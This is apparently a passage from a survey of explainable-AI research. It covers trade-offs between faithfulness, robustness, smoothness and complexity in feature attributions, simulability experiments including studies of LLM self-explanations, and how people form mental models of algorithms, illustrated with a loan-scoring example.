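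POE reformulates the other losses so that standard solvers can handle them. For the largest difference, it adds a variable for each input, requires that variable to be at least as large as every difference from that input, and minimises the sum of these variables. It treats absolute values in a similar way.

A drawback of a fixed list is that one applicant's attribution can change when another applicant is added. Suppose a third applicant, who earns €35,000 and so has a gradient of 0, joins the list, and r is 0.5 for every pair. Solving the equations again gives attributions of 2.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so the first applicant's attribution falls from 3 to 2.4.

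To explain inputs that arrive one at a time, POE needs an explanation function that covers every possible input. The function's value at each input depends on its values at neighbouring inputs, which depend on their own neighbours in turn. Tadesse and colleagues solve this with Gaussian process regression, which estimates a whole function from a sample of its values, using a kernel that sets how closely the values at two inputs tend to agree. They treat the gradients at a sample of inputs as noisy observations of the unknown explanation function. The noise allows the function to depart from the gradients, and the kernel encodes the requirement that it be robust and smooth.

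They prove that, as the sample grows and the prior assumption about the average attribution becomes completely vague, the most probable function approaches the one that minimises the weighted sum of losses over the whole input space. The bank could then keep one sample of reference inputs and use it to produce an explanation for each new applicant, without changing earlier explanations.

This result covers only gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness, and it requires a kernel to define the similarities between inputs. Tadesse and colleagues tested it on eight of their formulas and on ResNet-50, where they explained 1,000 images using a sample of up to 1,000 others. The total loss approached that of the fixed-input solution roughly exponentially as the sample grew. In a separate test with one feature, sampling near the input being explained worked better than spreading the same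 number of points over the whole range, provided the neighbourhood was at least about as wide as the kernel. But sampling this way requires a new calculation for every input.

### Why the properties conflict

A perfect faithfulness score under gradient matching requires every attribution to equal the gradient. If all inputs count as similar, a perfect robustness score requires every input to have the same attribution. Both scores are possible only if the gradient is the same everywhere, so the model must be linear. Tadesse and colleagues therefore say that no explanation can maximise all four properties unless the model is linear.

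A model must be linear for all four losses to reach zero together, but linearity is not sufficient. Suppose a linear model adds 4 points for each €1,000 of income and 1 point for each €1,000 of savings. The faithful attribution is (4, 1) for every applicant, so it is perfectly robust. But it is not smooth if income and savings count as similar features, and its complexity loss is 5 per applicant. The complexity loss reaches zero only when every attribution is zero, so all four losses can reach zero together only if the model's output never changes.

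An all-zero attribution has the best possible score on three of the four properties (complexity, robustness and smoothness) but is useless. Only the faithfulness term prevents this result, and the other terms can outweigh it. For the applicant with a gradient of 4, suppose we minimise (a − 4)² + c|a|, where a is the attribution and c is the weight on complexity. The solution is a = 4 − c/2 until it reaches zero, so a weight of 2 gives an attribution of 3, and a weight of 8 or more gives zero.

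The smallest entries reach zero first. If the target is the loan attribution from the first section, a weight of 0.04 on complexity moves every entry 0.02 closer to zero. Income changes from −0.38 to −0.36, which hardly matters, but gender, which the compliance officer needs, goes from −0.02 to zero. The total faithfulness loss is only 0.0024.

The conflict between faithfulness and robustness depends more on the choice of formula. Under gradient matching, any smoothing of the gradients is a loss of faithfulness by definition. If faithfulness is measured by infidelity instead, smoothing can improve it. Suppose the bank measures infidelity for income changes of €2,000 up or down. For the applicant on €29,000, a rise of €2,000 adds 4 points, or 2 per €1,000, while a fall of €2,000 removes 8, or 4 per €1,000. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is the average, 3. The same calculation for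 the applicant on €31,000 gives 1. POE found the same two attributions with r = 0.5, and by this measure they are more faithful than the gradients as well as more robust. Each has an infidelity of 4, compared with 8 for the gradient. Smoothing all the way to 2 for both applicants raises the infidelity back to 8.

This fits Yeh and colleagues' finding that restrained smoothing improved both infidelity and sensitivity in most cases on image classifiers. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) instead emphasise the drawback of smoothing. They argue that methods such as GradCAM produce smoother pictures by, in effect, explaining a surrogate for the model, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap". Both can be right, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the input, while people often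 ask about larger ones.

Other conflicts arise however much the explanation is smoothed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, such as a person's salary and total income, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to one model may change after retraining. Averaging attributions over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the overlapping features tied.

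### POE against four other methods

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that can handle several properties. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at random points around the input, and a setting δ controls how far away the points are. LIME has a similar setting. Researchers often use these settings to make explanations more robust, but the comparison showed that they are unreliable controls.

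Increasing δ, the standard deviation of the noise, made SmoothGrad less faithful to a cubic function without making it more robust. With one feature, the gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over normally distributed points around x gives 3x² + 3δ². The extra 3δ² moves every attribution away from the gradient by the same amount, so the differences between attributions, and therefore the robustness, don't change. For the exponential function, averaging multiplies every gradient by a number greater than 1. This moves the attributions away from the gradients and further apart, so the explanation becomes both less faithful and less robust.

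The first multi-property method, AGG, comes from *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024). It combines existing attributions using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and finds the best weights with a quadratic program. For a wide class of metrics, the combination scores at least as well as the weighted average of the individual attributions' scores. On the image classifier VGG16, the most robust single method had an average sensitivity of 0.515 (lower is better), and AGG reduced this to 0.424 when it optimised for robustness. When it optimised for faithfulness instead, its sensitivity was 0.644, worse than the 0.596 for an unweighted average of all the attributions.

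AGG cannot produce an attribution outside the range of those it combines. If two methods give the applicant on €29,000 attributions of 4 and 3.5, no mix of them can reach 3. In the comparison by Tadesse and colleagues, AGG combined three SmoothGrad and three LIME explanations, and its results were poor where those explanations were poor.

*Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents MOFAE, a method that looks for many trade-offs at once. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate explanations and keeps the better ones. Wang and colleagues report better faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity than six other methods on eight datasets. Tadesse and colleagues object that the user cannot direct the search to a particular trade-off. In their tests, MOFAE sometimes missed large parts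 of the Pareto front or returned explanations that were not on it.

POE found the whole front for most functions, and changing its weights moved the result along the front. On small problems, it took less than a hundredth of a second for each setting of the weights, compared with 33 seconds for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. Tadesse and colleagues say that large quadratic programs slow it down considerably.

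These results show that the optimiser works, but not that its explanations are good. POE minimises the same losses that the comparison used as scores, so it had to score well if the solver worked. Most of the test functions were simple formulas with three features, such as sums of cubes, sines or exponentials. Smaller tests used ten features, a neural network with one hidden layer, and ResNet on ten images. None of the tests involved users.

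The main comparison also used an unusual notion of robustness. Every pair of inputs counted as equally similar, however far apart they were. The equations for two applicants then extend to N inputs:

aₙ = ḡ + (gₙ − ḡ)/(1 + rN)

Here ḡ is the average gradient and r again counts each pair once. As r grows, every input's attribution approaches ḡ. The most robust explanations in this test were therefore close to a single global explanation. Giving all applicants nearly the same explanation is a different goal from giving similar applicants similar reasons.

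### Newer methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 optimise other types of explanation or other sets of properties. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) tunes layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the input pixels. It uses an evolutionary search because its metrics have no usable gradients. Optimising for sparseness produced highlights that followed the edges of objects, while optimising for faithfulness or low sensitivity highlighted broad regions. The choice of objective can therefore change which parts of an image the same classifier appears to rely on. The paper's faithfulness scores need checking, because it reports a score of 1.46 for a measure it defines as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1.

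In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) concentrate on faithfulness, training a network to produce attributions that do well on ten faithfulness metrics at once. They start with explanations from existing methods, discard near-duplicates and keep those that pass a threshold on every metric. Across 12 tasks, the trained network had the best overall faithfulness. They also prove that a certain attribution would be optimal on all ten metrics, but the proof assumes that one attribution gives the best correlation for every possible collection of feature sets. Such an attribution exists if the model just adds up separate positive effects, but it is not guaranteed to exist when features interact, so the proof does not rule out the conflicts described in the previous section.

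*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the curves that show how the output changes as features are removed or added in order of importance. On image classifiers, its method was on average more faithful, faster and more robust than leading attribution methods. The paper assumes without argument that these curves are the right definition of faithfulness.

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) lets the user set weights, much as POE does. The method explains models that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Each explanation is a small connected part of the graph, and the weights control its fidelity, stability and interpretability. The method measures interpretability by comparing the explanation with a library of familiar patterns that the user supplies, so the same explanation can score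 differently for different users.

The library for MUTAG, a set of molecules, contained twenty chemical patterns. Fidelity and interpretability conflicted only when fidelity had between about 27% and 64% of their combined weight. Below that range, increasing fidelity's weight improved fidelity without reducing interpretability. Above it, increasing the weight reduced interpretability without improving fidelity. There was no conflict on BA-2Motif, an artificial dataset, because the library contained exactly the two shapes that determine the correct label. The size of the trade-off may therefore depend on how well familiar concepts match the ones the model uses.

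Weights can also fail to work as expected. On MUTAG, the stability weight had almost no effect because stability rose and fell with fidelity anyway. A weight's effect also depends on the units used. In the income example, a complexity weight of 2 gives an attribution of 3 points per €1,000. If the bank measures income in single euros, the gradient is 0.004 and the same weight gives an attribution of zero. Verma and colleagues rescale fidelity and interpretability for each dataset to make their weights comparable, but someone still has to choose the scale.

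A weighted sum can miss some of the best trade-offs. Suppose there are only three possible explanations, with losses of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two properties. None dominates another. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced explanation always has a total of 6, but one of the extreme explanations always has a total of 5 or less, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced one. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. One remedy is to minimise one loss while capping the other. With a cap of 7 on the second loss, the computer would choose the balanced explanation. POE avoids the problem when its similarities are not negative, because its attributions can vary continuously and its losses are bowl-shaped or V-shaped.

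### Choosing a trade-off

Another approach is to show users several of the best trade-offs and let them choose. Joshi and colleagues do this for surrogate decision trees, trading agreement with the model against a measure of explainability that the user specifies. Finding all of the best trade-offs takes a lot of computation, so they first run a quick search and then use a logic solver to check that no slightly better tree exists near each result. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) gives people such as refused loan applicants a range of changes that would reverse the decision. It filters out unrealistic combinations, and no change on the list is better than another by every measure of feasibility.

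In *Pareto-Optimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Bounia (2026) optimises explanations that list enough features to make a decision probable. The user can set weights on size, accuracy and personal preferences, or explore the Pareto front interactively. The user can also rank the preferences strictly, so that a lower one counts only after the higher ones. Bounia proves that finding the best explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and therefore provides approximate methods.

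All these methods still need someone to know what the explanation is for. In the income example, the applicant on €31,000 could receive any attribution from 0 to 2, and each belongs to a best trade-off. If she wants to know whether a pay rise would improve her score, 0 is right. If she expects her income to fall by €2,000, 2 is right, because she would lose 4 points, or 2 per €1,000. The optimiser has no information about which question she is asking. Studies of which properties help with which tasks, covered in "Properties as a link between explanation methods and tasks", can narrow the choice.

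## Simulability: whether a person can predict the model

A bank could optimise its attributions for every property in the previous section and still not know whether readers learn anything from them. One way to find out is to measure simulability (also spelled simulatability), which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs using the explanation.

### Two kinds of prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two prediction tasks, and Hase and Bansal (2020) turned them into a controlled experiment in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, such as a new loan application. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, a loan officer might learn why the model refused an applicant, then predict whether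 it would still have refused the applicant if she had never missed a payment. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two definitions.

The refused applicant is asking a counterfactual question. Forward simulation is more useful to someone vetting the whole model, because future applicants will not be small variations on past ones.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose a model predicts whether applicants will repay their loans and is right 90% of the time. A banker who always judged applicants correctly would agree with the model about 90% of them, without knowing anything about how it works. More generally, let a be the probability that the model is right and b the probability that the reader is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, then on a yes-or-no question

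agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers the cases that the reader and the model both get right, and the second covers the cases they both get wrong. With a = 0.9, a reader who judges 80% of applicants correctly will agree with the model 74% of the time. A reader who judges every applicant correctly will agree with it 90% of the time, and the difference comes entirely from how well the two readers judge loans.

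Hase and Bansal dealt with this partly by choosing test inputs so that the model was right on half of them. Then a = ½, and the formula gives ½ whatever the value of b. But this only works if the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the same ironic film review fools both, they will agree on the wrong answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models standing in for readers often share the explained model's errors. People may do so too.

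The experiment therefore also needs a baseline, which is how well people predict the model without explanations. What matters is the gain:

gain = P[h_E(x′) = f(x′)] − P[h₀(x′) = f(x′)]

Here h_E is the mental model of someone who has seen explanations, h₀ is the mental model of someone who has seen only examples of the model's outputs, and P is the share of test inputs x′ on which the person correctly predicts the model's output. If the banker scores 90% without explanations and 91% with them, the gain is one percentage point. The gain could not have been more than ten points, which is another reason to include plenty of the model's mistakes in the test.

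### An early test of five methods

Hase and Bansal's forward test had four steps.

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. The changed inputs were balanced too, with half changing the model's output and half leaving it the same.

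Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared LIME with three other methods and with a combination of all four. Anchor, one of the other methods, gives a rule under which the model's output almost always stays the same. Prototype, another of them, shows a typical case that the model treats as similar to the one being explained.

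Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and Prototype raised it by nearly 10 points on counterfactual questions. These were the only two statistically significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The other 18 results are not strong evidence that the explanations failed, because most of the estimates had a margin of error of around 9 points or more. All participants first made predictions without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

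An explanation can be correct but not help a person predict the model's output in a new case. In one example, the model called a review positive, and Anchor gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition. When the review was changed, with "teary" replacing "bittersweet" among other edits, the model switched to negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for predicting the model's output without the word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions about this review were right.

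### A printout of the weights and a leaked answer

The most faithful explanation possible is a full printout of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, because a computer could use them to reproduce every output exactly. But as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* points out, people cannot easily interpret weights, so the printout has almost no simulability.

Even a very small printout of a model can give people too much information. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to work with a linear model that priced apartments in New York. The model added a fixed amount for each unit of a feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Participants saw a version with either two or eight features. Within each group, some saw the amounts and others saw only the resulting price.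 The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded prices for the ordinary apartments in the test.

People who saw the two-feature model with its amounts were the best at guessing the model's prices. People who saw all eight amounts had everything they needed to calculate the price exactly, but they were the worst at guessing it, even worse than people who saw no amounts.

An explanation can also make prediction easy without teaching the reader anything. Suppose the bank's explanation is "the model refused this application because its risk estimate was too high". Anyone who reads it can predict the refusal, but it doesn't help them predict the decision on the next applicant. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example for images, in which a highlighted map merely encodes the classifier's answer.

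Researchers have tried to correct for such leaks. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, count an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. In their study a language model played the observer. They calculate the average gain separately for the two groups and then take the mean:

LAS = ½(average gain when the explanation leaks + average gain when it does not)

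Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Without explanations, a reader correctly predicts 60 of the 90 outputs whose explanations leak, and 6 of the other 10. With explanations, she predicts all 90 correctly but only 5 of the other 10. Her accuracy rises by 29 percentage points overall. It rises by 33 points where the explanations leak and falls by 10 where they don't, so the adjusted score, which is the average of these two changes, is about 12.

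One drawback of the adjustment is that even a small group counts for half the score. In this example, one more correct prediction among the last ten would raise the adjusted score by 5 points. Small groups are likely in practice, since Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. They do not consider a leak a fault in itself. A good reason usually points to its conclusion, so a reader who learns that an applicant has missed ten payments can guess the outcome.

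A simpler solution is to test people on inputs that weren't explained to them, as Hase and Bansal did. Counterfactual simulation does this automatically, though the original answer can still be a strong hint if the change to the input is trivial.

### Predicting from a model's own words

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* applied counterfactual simulation to models' self-explanations in 2023. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation helps the reader predict the model only if the model does give that answer, even though the answer is false.

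GPT-4 once answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was factually correct but gave the reader a wrong idea of the model.

For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten new questions. Three people then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They could use common sense to fill gaps, but had to follow the explanation where it applied. If C* is the set of questions for which it implied an answer, then

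precision = the share of questions x′ in C* for which h(x′) = f(x′)

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

Both measures are necessary, because an explanation could have perfect precision while implying answers only to near-copies of the original question. The study found almost no correlation between the two.

On yes-or-no questions of fact, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 84% when it explained after answering and 81% when it reasoned first. For GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77%. The method could at least detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to give explanations that people like may not help people predict what the models will do.

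It is hard to say how much the explanations helped, because nobody made the same predictions without them. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly. If the new questions were about as difficult, a reader who knew the right answers could have ignored the explanations, predicted the right answer every time, and been nearly as accurate as the people who used the explanations.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline by asking 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions both with and without its explanations. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct answers in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations consistently help people predict the model, but a gain this small from so few participants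 is weak evidence for that. The gain is also smaller than those *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found with models as the predictors, although that study used different models and questions.

The gain depended on the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the researchers added background facts to the original question, but fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also settled the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

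### Saliency maps on three image tasks

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels that most influence the output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that these maps helped people learn about some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images.

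Colin and colleagues ran a larger study to find out when maps help. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of about 240 on each of three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves. The model had learned to classify the animals by their background, such as snow or grass, and people had to discover this bias.
- Leaves. The model distinguished two plant families that people without training cannot easily tell apart.
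- Foxes. The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to work out when it would fail.

Each participant saw only one type of map or none, which removed the practice effect. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The test images came without maps, so a map could not reveal the answer. Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group that saw no maps, and averaged the results over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

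| Type of map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control in the last row shows that having something extra to look at did not by itself improve predictions. GradCAM was the most useful of the six methods for exposing the background bias. People who saw its maps reached 84% accuracy by the last round, compared with 63% for those who saw no maps. On the foxes, none of the six methods was significantly better than having no map.

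Faithfulness did not explain these differences. Colin and colleagues measured it by removing the most important pixels. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but there was no clear pattern for the leaves.

They suggest that the foxes were difficult because a map shows which regions influenced the model but not which features of those regions mattered. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but both species have ears, and a highlighted ear does not show whether the model responded to its length, shape or colour. Maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this account. The account is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks, which differed in many other ways.

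### Changing only how correct the explanation is

Comparing explanation methods cannot show whether faithfulness matters, because their maps also differ in size, sharpness and complexity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making artificial explanations that differed only in correctness.

The researchers showed 200 people jagged curves, each with 200 points in time. The curves were random except for one stretch of 30 points, where the researchers had added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so the important stretch was hard to spot. A coloured heatmap over the curve indicated which part the "AI" had used. The researchers used no real model and set each classification according to the shape they had added, so they knew the correct explanation exactly.

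In a fully correct explanation, the heatmap covered the right stretch of the curve, with some noise added for realism. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Each participant saw one level of correctness throughout. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's classification after each guess, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmap was visible during the test, but it could not reveal the answer because it showed only where the shape was. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

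| Overlap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 (27%) |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 (33%) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 (8%) |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 (4%) |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points, which is two extra mistakes in 20. Cohen's d expresses the difference as a multiple of the typical spread between people.

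| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | −0.31 | Inconclusive |
| 70% with 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | −0.76 | Lower |
| 55% with 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | −0.87 | Lower |
| 70% with 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | −0.51 | Lower |
| 55% with 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | −0.15 | No meaningful difference |

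Correctness matters, since explanations that were 70% correct led to much worse predictions than fully correct ones. The comparison of 85% with 100% is consistent with both a fall of more than 10 points and no fall at all. This uncertainty makes it harder to choose between explanation methods, because Baer and colleagues think real methods could plausibly differ in correctness by about this much.

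They interpret the lack of a further fall below 70% as a sign of a threshold. But accuracy at 70% was only 4 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit these results about as well as a threshold.

Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others did little better than chance. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap, not the curve.

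Even good predictors often gave the wrong answer to that question. Of the 23 who scored at least 80% with fully correct explanations, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Conversely, of the 17 people who described the right rule at 85% correctness, only 8 scored 80% or more.

Some of this may be noise, because abstract shapes are hard to describe in a sentence and the researchers counted a brief mention of peaks as correct. Some participants may also have learned to match the shape under the heatmap to a class without correctly understanding the AI's rule. That would be enough to pass the test, but it would not work without the heatmap.

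The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot measure the gain defined above. It also cannot show whether the 70% explanations were merely useless or drew attention to the wrong place. Its percentages measure overlap with a known region, and there is no way to convert them into the infidelity or comprehensiveness scores that researchers report for real models.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

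Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model are better at noticing when it is wrong, in four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. Their pricing model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Participants saw the model's price and then gave their own estimate.

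In the first two experiments, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. The result was the same in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, the easiest to predict when visible. Visibility made no difference in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just considered. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price before giving their own, so those who predicted the model well had just written down a price that was too high. Anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment dropped that step and the effect remained. The other possible reason is that the visible amounts distracted people from the odd layout. The difference largely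 disappeared when a message told participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, which supports this explanation.

Understanding the model also did not help people decide when to rely on it. On ordinary apartments, the model's prices were more accurate than the participants' own estimates, so people would have done best to copy them. Those who saw the simple, visible model followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. These results come from laypeople working with one linear model, and professional valuers might behave differently. Even so, a bank cannot assume that staff who can predict a loan model's decisions will also catch its errors.

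A gain in simulability is still good evidence that readers learned something useful from an explanation, at least about inputs like those in the test. The choice of inputs can matter a lot. Suppose the loan model takes points off every woman's score, but this changes the decision for only 1 in 100 applicants. A compliance officer who believed the model ignored gender, but knew everything else about it, would predict 99% of its decisions correctly. She would do much worse on pairs of borderline applications that differed only in gender. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* recommends that the people who build and use a model decide which inputs matter to them. In this case, someone would have to suspect discrimination before choosing the inputs that reveal it.

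## Mental-model alignment: whether a person's picture of the model is right

Mental-model alignment is the degree to which a person's mental model, the internal picture they use to predict a system's behaviour, matches the system in the respects that matter for their task. The compliance officer who wrongly believes that the loan model ignores gender can still predict 99% of its decisions, but her mental model is poorly aligned because her job is to find out whether the model uses gender. A mental model doesn't have to be right in every respect. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can use without knowing how the cooling cycle works.

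### Right predictions from a wrong picture

Popowski and colleagues measured both predictions and mental models in an experiment with 1,250 people. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, then predicted more pairs without feedback. They also described how they thought the ranking worked, and two researchers scored each description from 0 (no real match with the algorithm) to 3 (a complete match).

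People with a right picture of the algorithm nearly always predicted well. Those whose descriptions scored 3 averaged 97.5% accuracy and those who scored 2 averaged 90%, compared with 55% for people whose descriptions were completely wrong. But good predictions were weak evidence of a right picture. While 133 people scored 2 or 3, about 100 others predicted at least 80% of the pairs correctly even though their descriptions matched the algorithm weakly or not at all.

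These people had found a feature that happened to correlate with the real rule. One participant ranked the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes, ranking them by replies gave the same answer for every pair, so someone who thought it used replies could not have discovered the mistake.

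Such a mistake matters when a person acts on it. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and people with high incomes usually have large savings. An applicant who thinks the model uses savings will predict most of its decisions correctly, but saving more will not get her a loan.

A person can also have an accurate picture of a model but predict its outputs badly. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who saw all eight amounts in the pricing model had a correct and complete account of it but were the worst at guessing its prices. Similarly, a loan officer might know which features count and in which direction, but misjudge borderline applications because he doesn't know the cut-off. He could still know enough to advise applicants on what to improve.

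Popowski and colleagues gave their participants no explanations, so the experiment shows what people infer from a system's behaviour. Participants predicted an algorithm's output best when it followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as a person would. Their predictions were 85% accurate on average for these algorithms and 54% for the rest. They predicted a language model's ratings of writing quality much better than a simple measure of how many commas a post contained, which shows that computational simplicity was not enough to make an algorithm predictable.

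### Finding out what a person believes

We have to find out how a person pictures a model before we can judge whether that picture is right. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) reviews 88 studies that tried to find out how people picture AI systems. Some covered how people thought the system behaved, and others covered how they thought it worked inside. Researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models.

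One method is to ask people to describe the model in their own words. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that researchers typically use structured interviews, or question people about their thoughts while they do another task. This can reveal beliefs that the researcher never considered, but people cannot always put what they know into words. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted well but described the wrong rule, perhaps because of this difficulty. Descriptions can also be too vague to be wrong. One of Popowski's participants thought the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether a post was about Trump or Biden, but some combination of these would fit almost any ranking.

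Direct questions about causes are easier to score. A researcher could ask the compliance officer whether the model would have approved a certain woman's application if she had been a man. *How to Answer Why* (2020) suggests recording people's beliefs as rules, so that researchers can measure how an explanation changes those beliefs, but leaves testing this idea to later work. But direct questions reveal only the beliefs someone thought to ask about, and they can create new ones. An officer who had never considered gender may start to suspect that the model uses it once she hears the question.

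*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that questioning people during a task seriously damages their experience of it. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that researchers can also learn about mental models from what players do in a game. This avoids interrupting them, but players with different mental models can make the same move.

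Researchers can also ask where the system will fail. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions a study in which participants gave reasons why an AI system might do so. This tests the part of the picture that people need when they decide whether to accept a recommendation. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Their experiments showed that three things affect how well people learn it:

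- Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe. "The model is wrong about self-employed applicants" is easier to learn than "the model is wrong about self-employed applicants under 30 with large savings".
- Stochasticity is how far the errors depend on chance. If the model is wrong about only some self-employed applicants, with no pattern to which ones, staff will find it harder to know when to overrule it.
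- Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. With sixty features there are many more possible patterns to consider than with six.

People learn a model's error boundary more easily when it is simple and consistent, so a bank might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes its staff can anticipate. But people can know where a model errs without knowing why. The loan officer could learn to distrust the model's refusals of self-employed applicants without knowing whether it uses gender.

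### What readers add to an explanation

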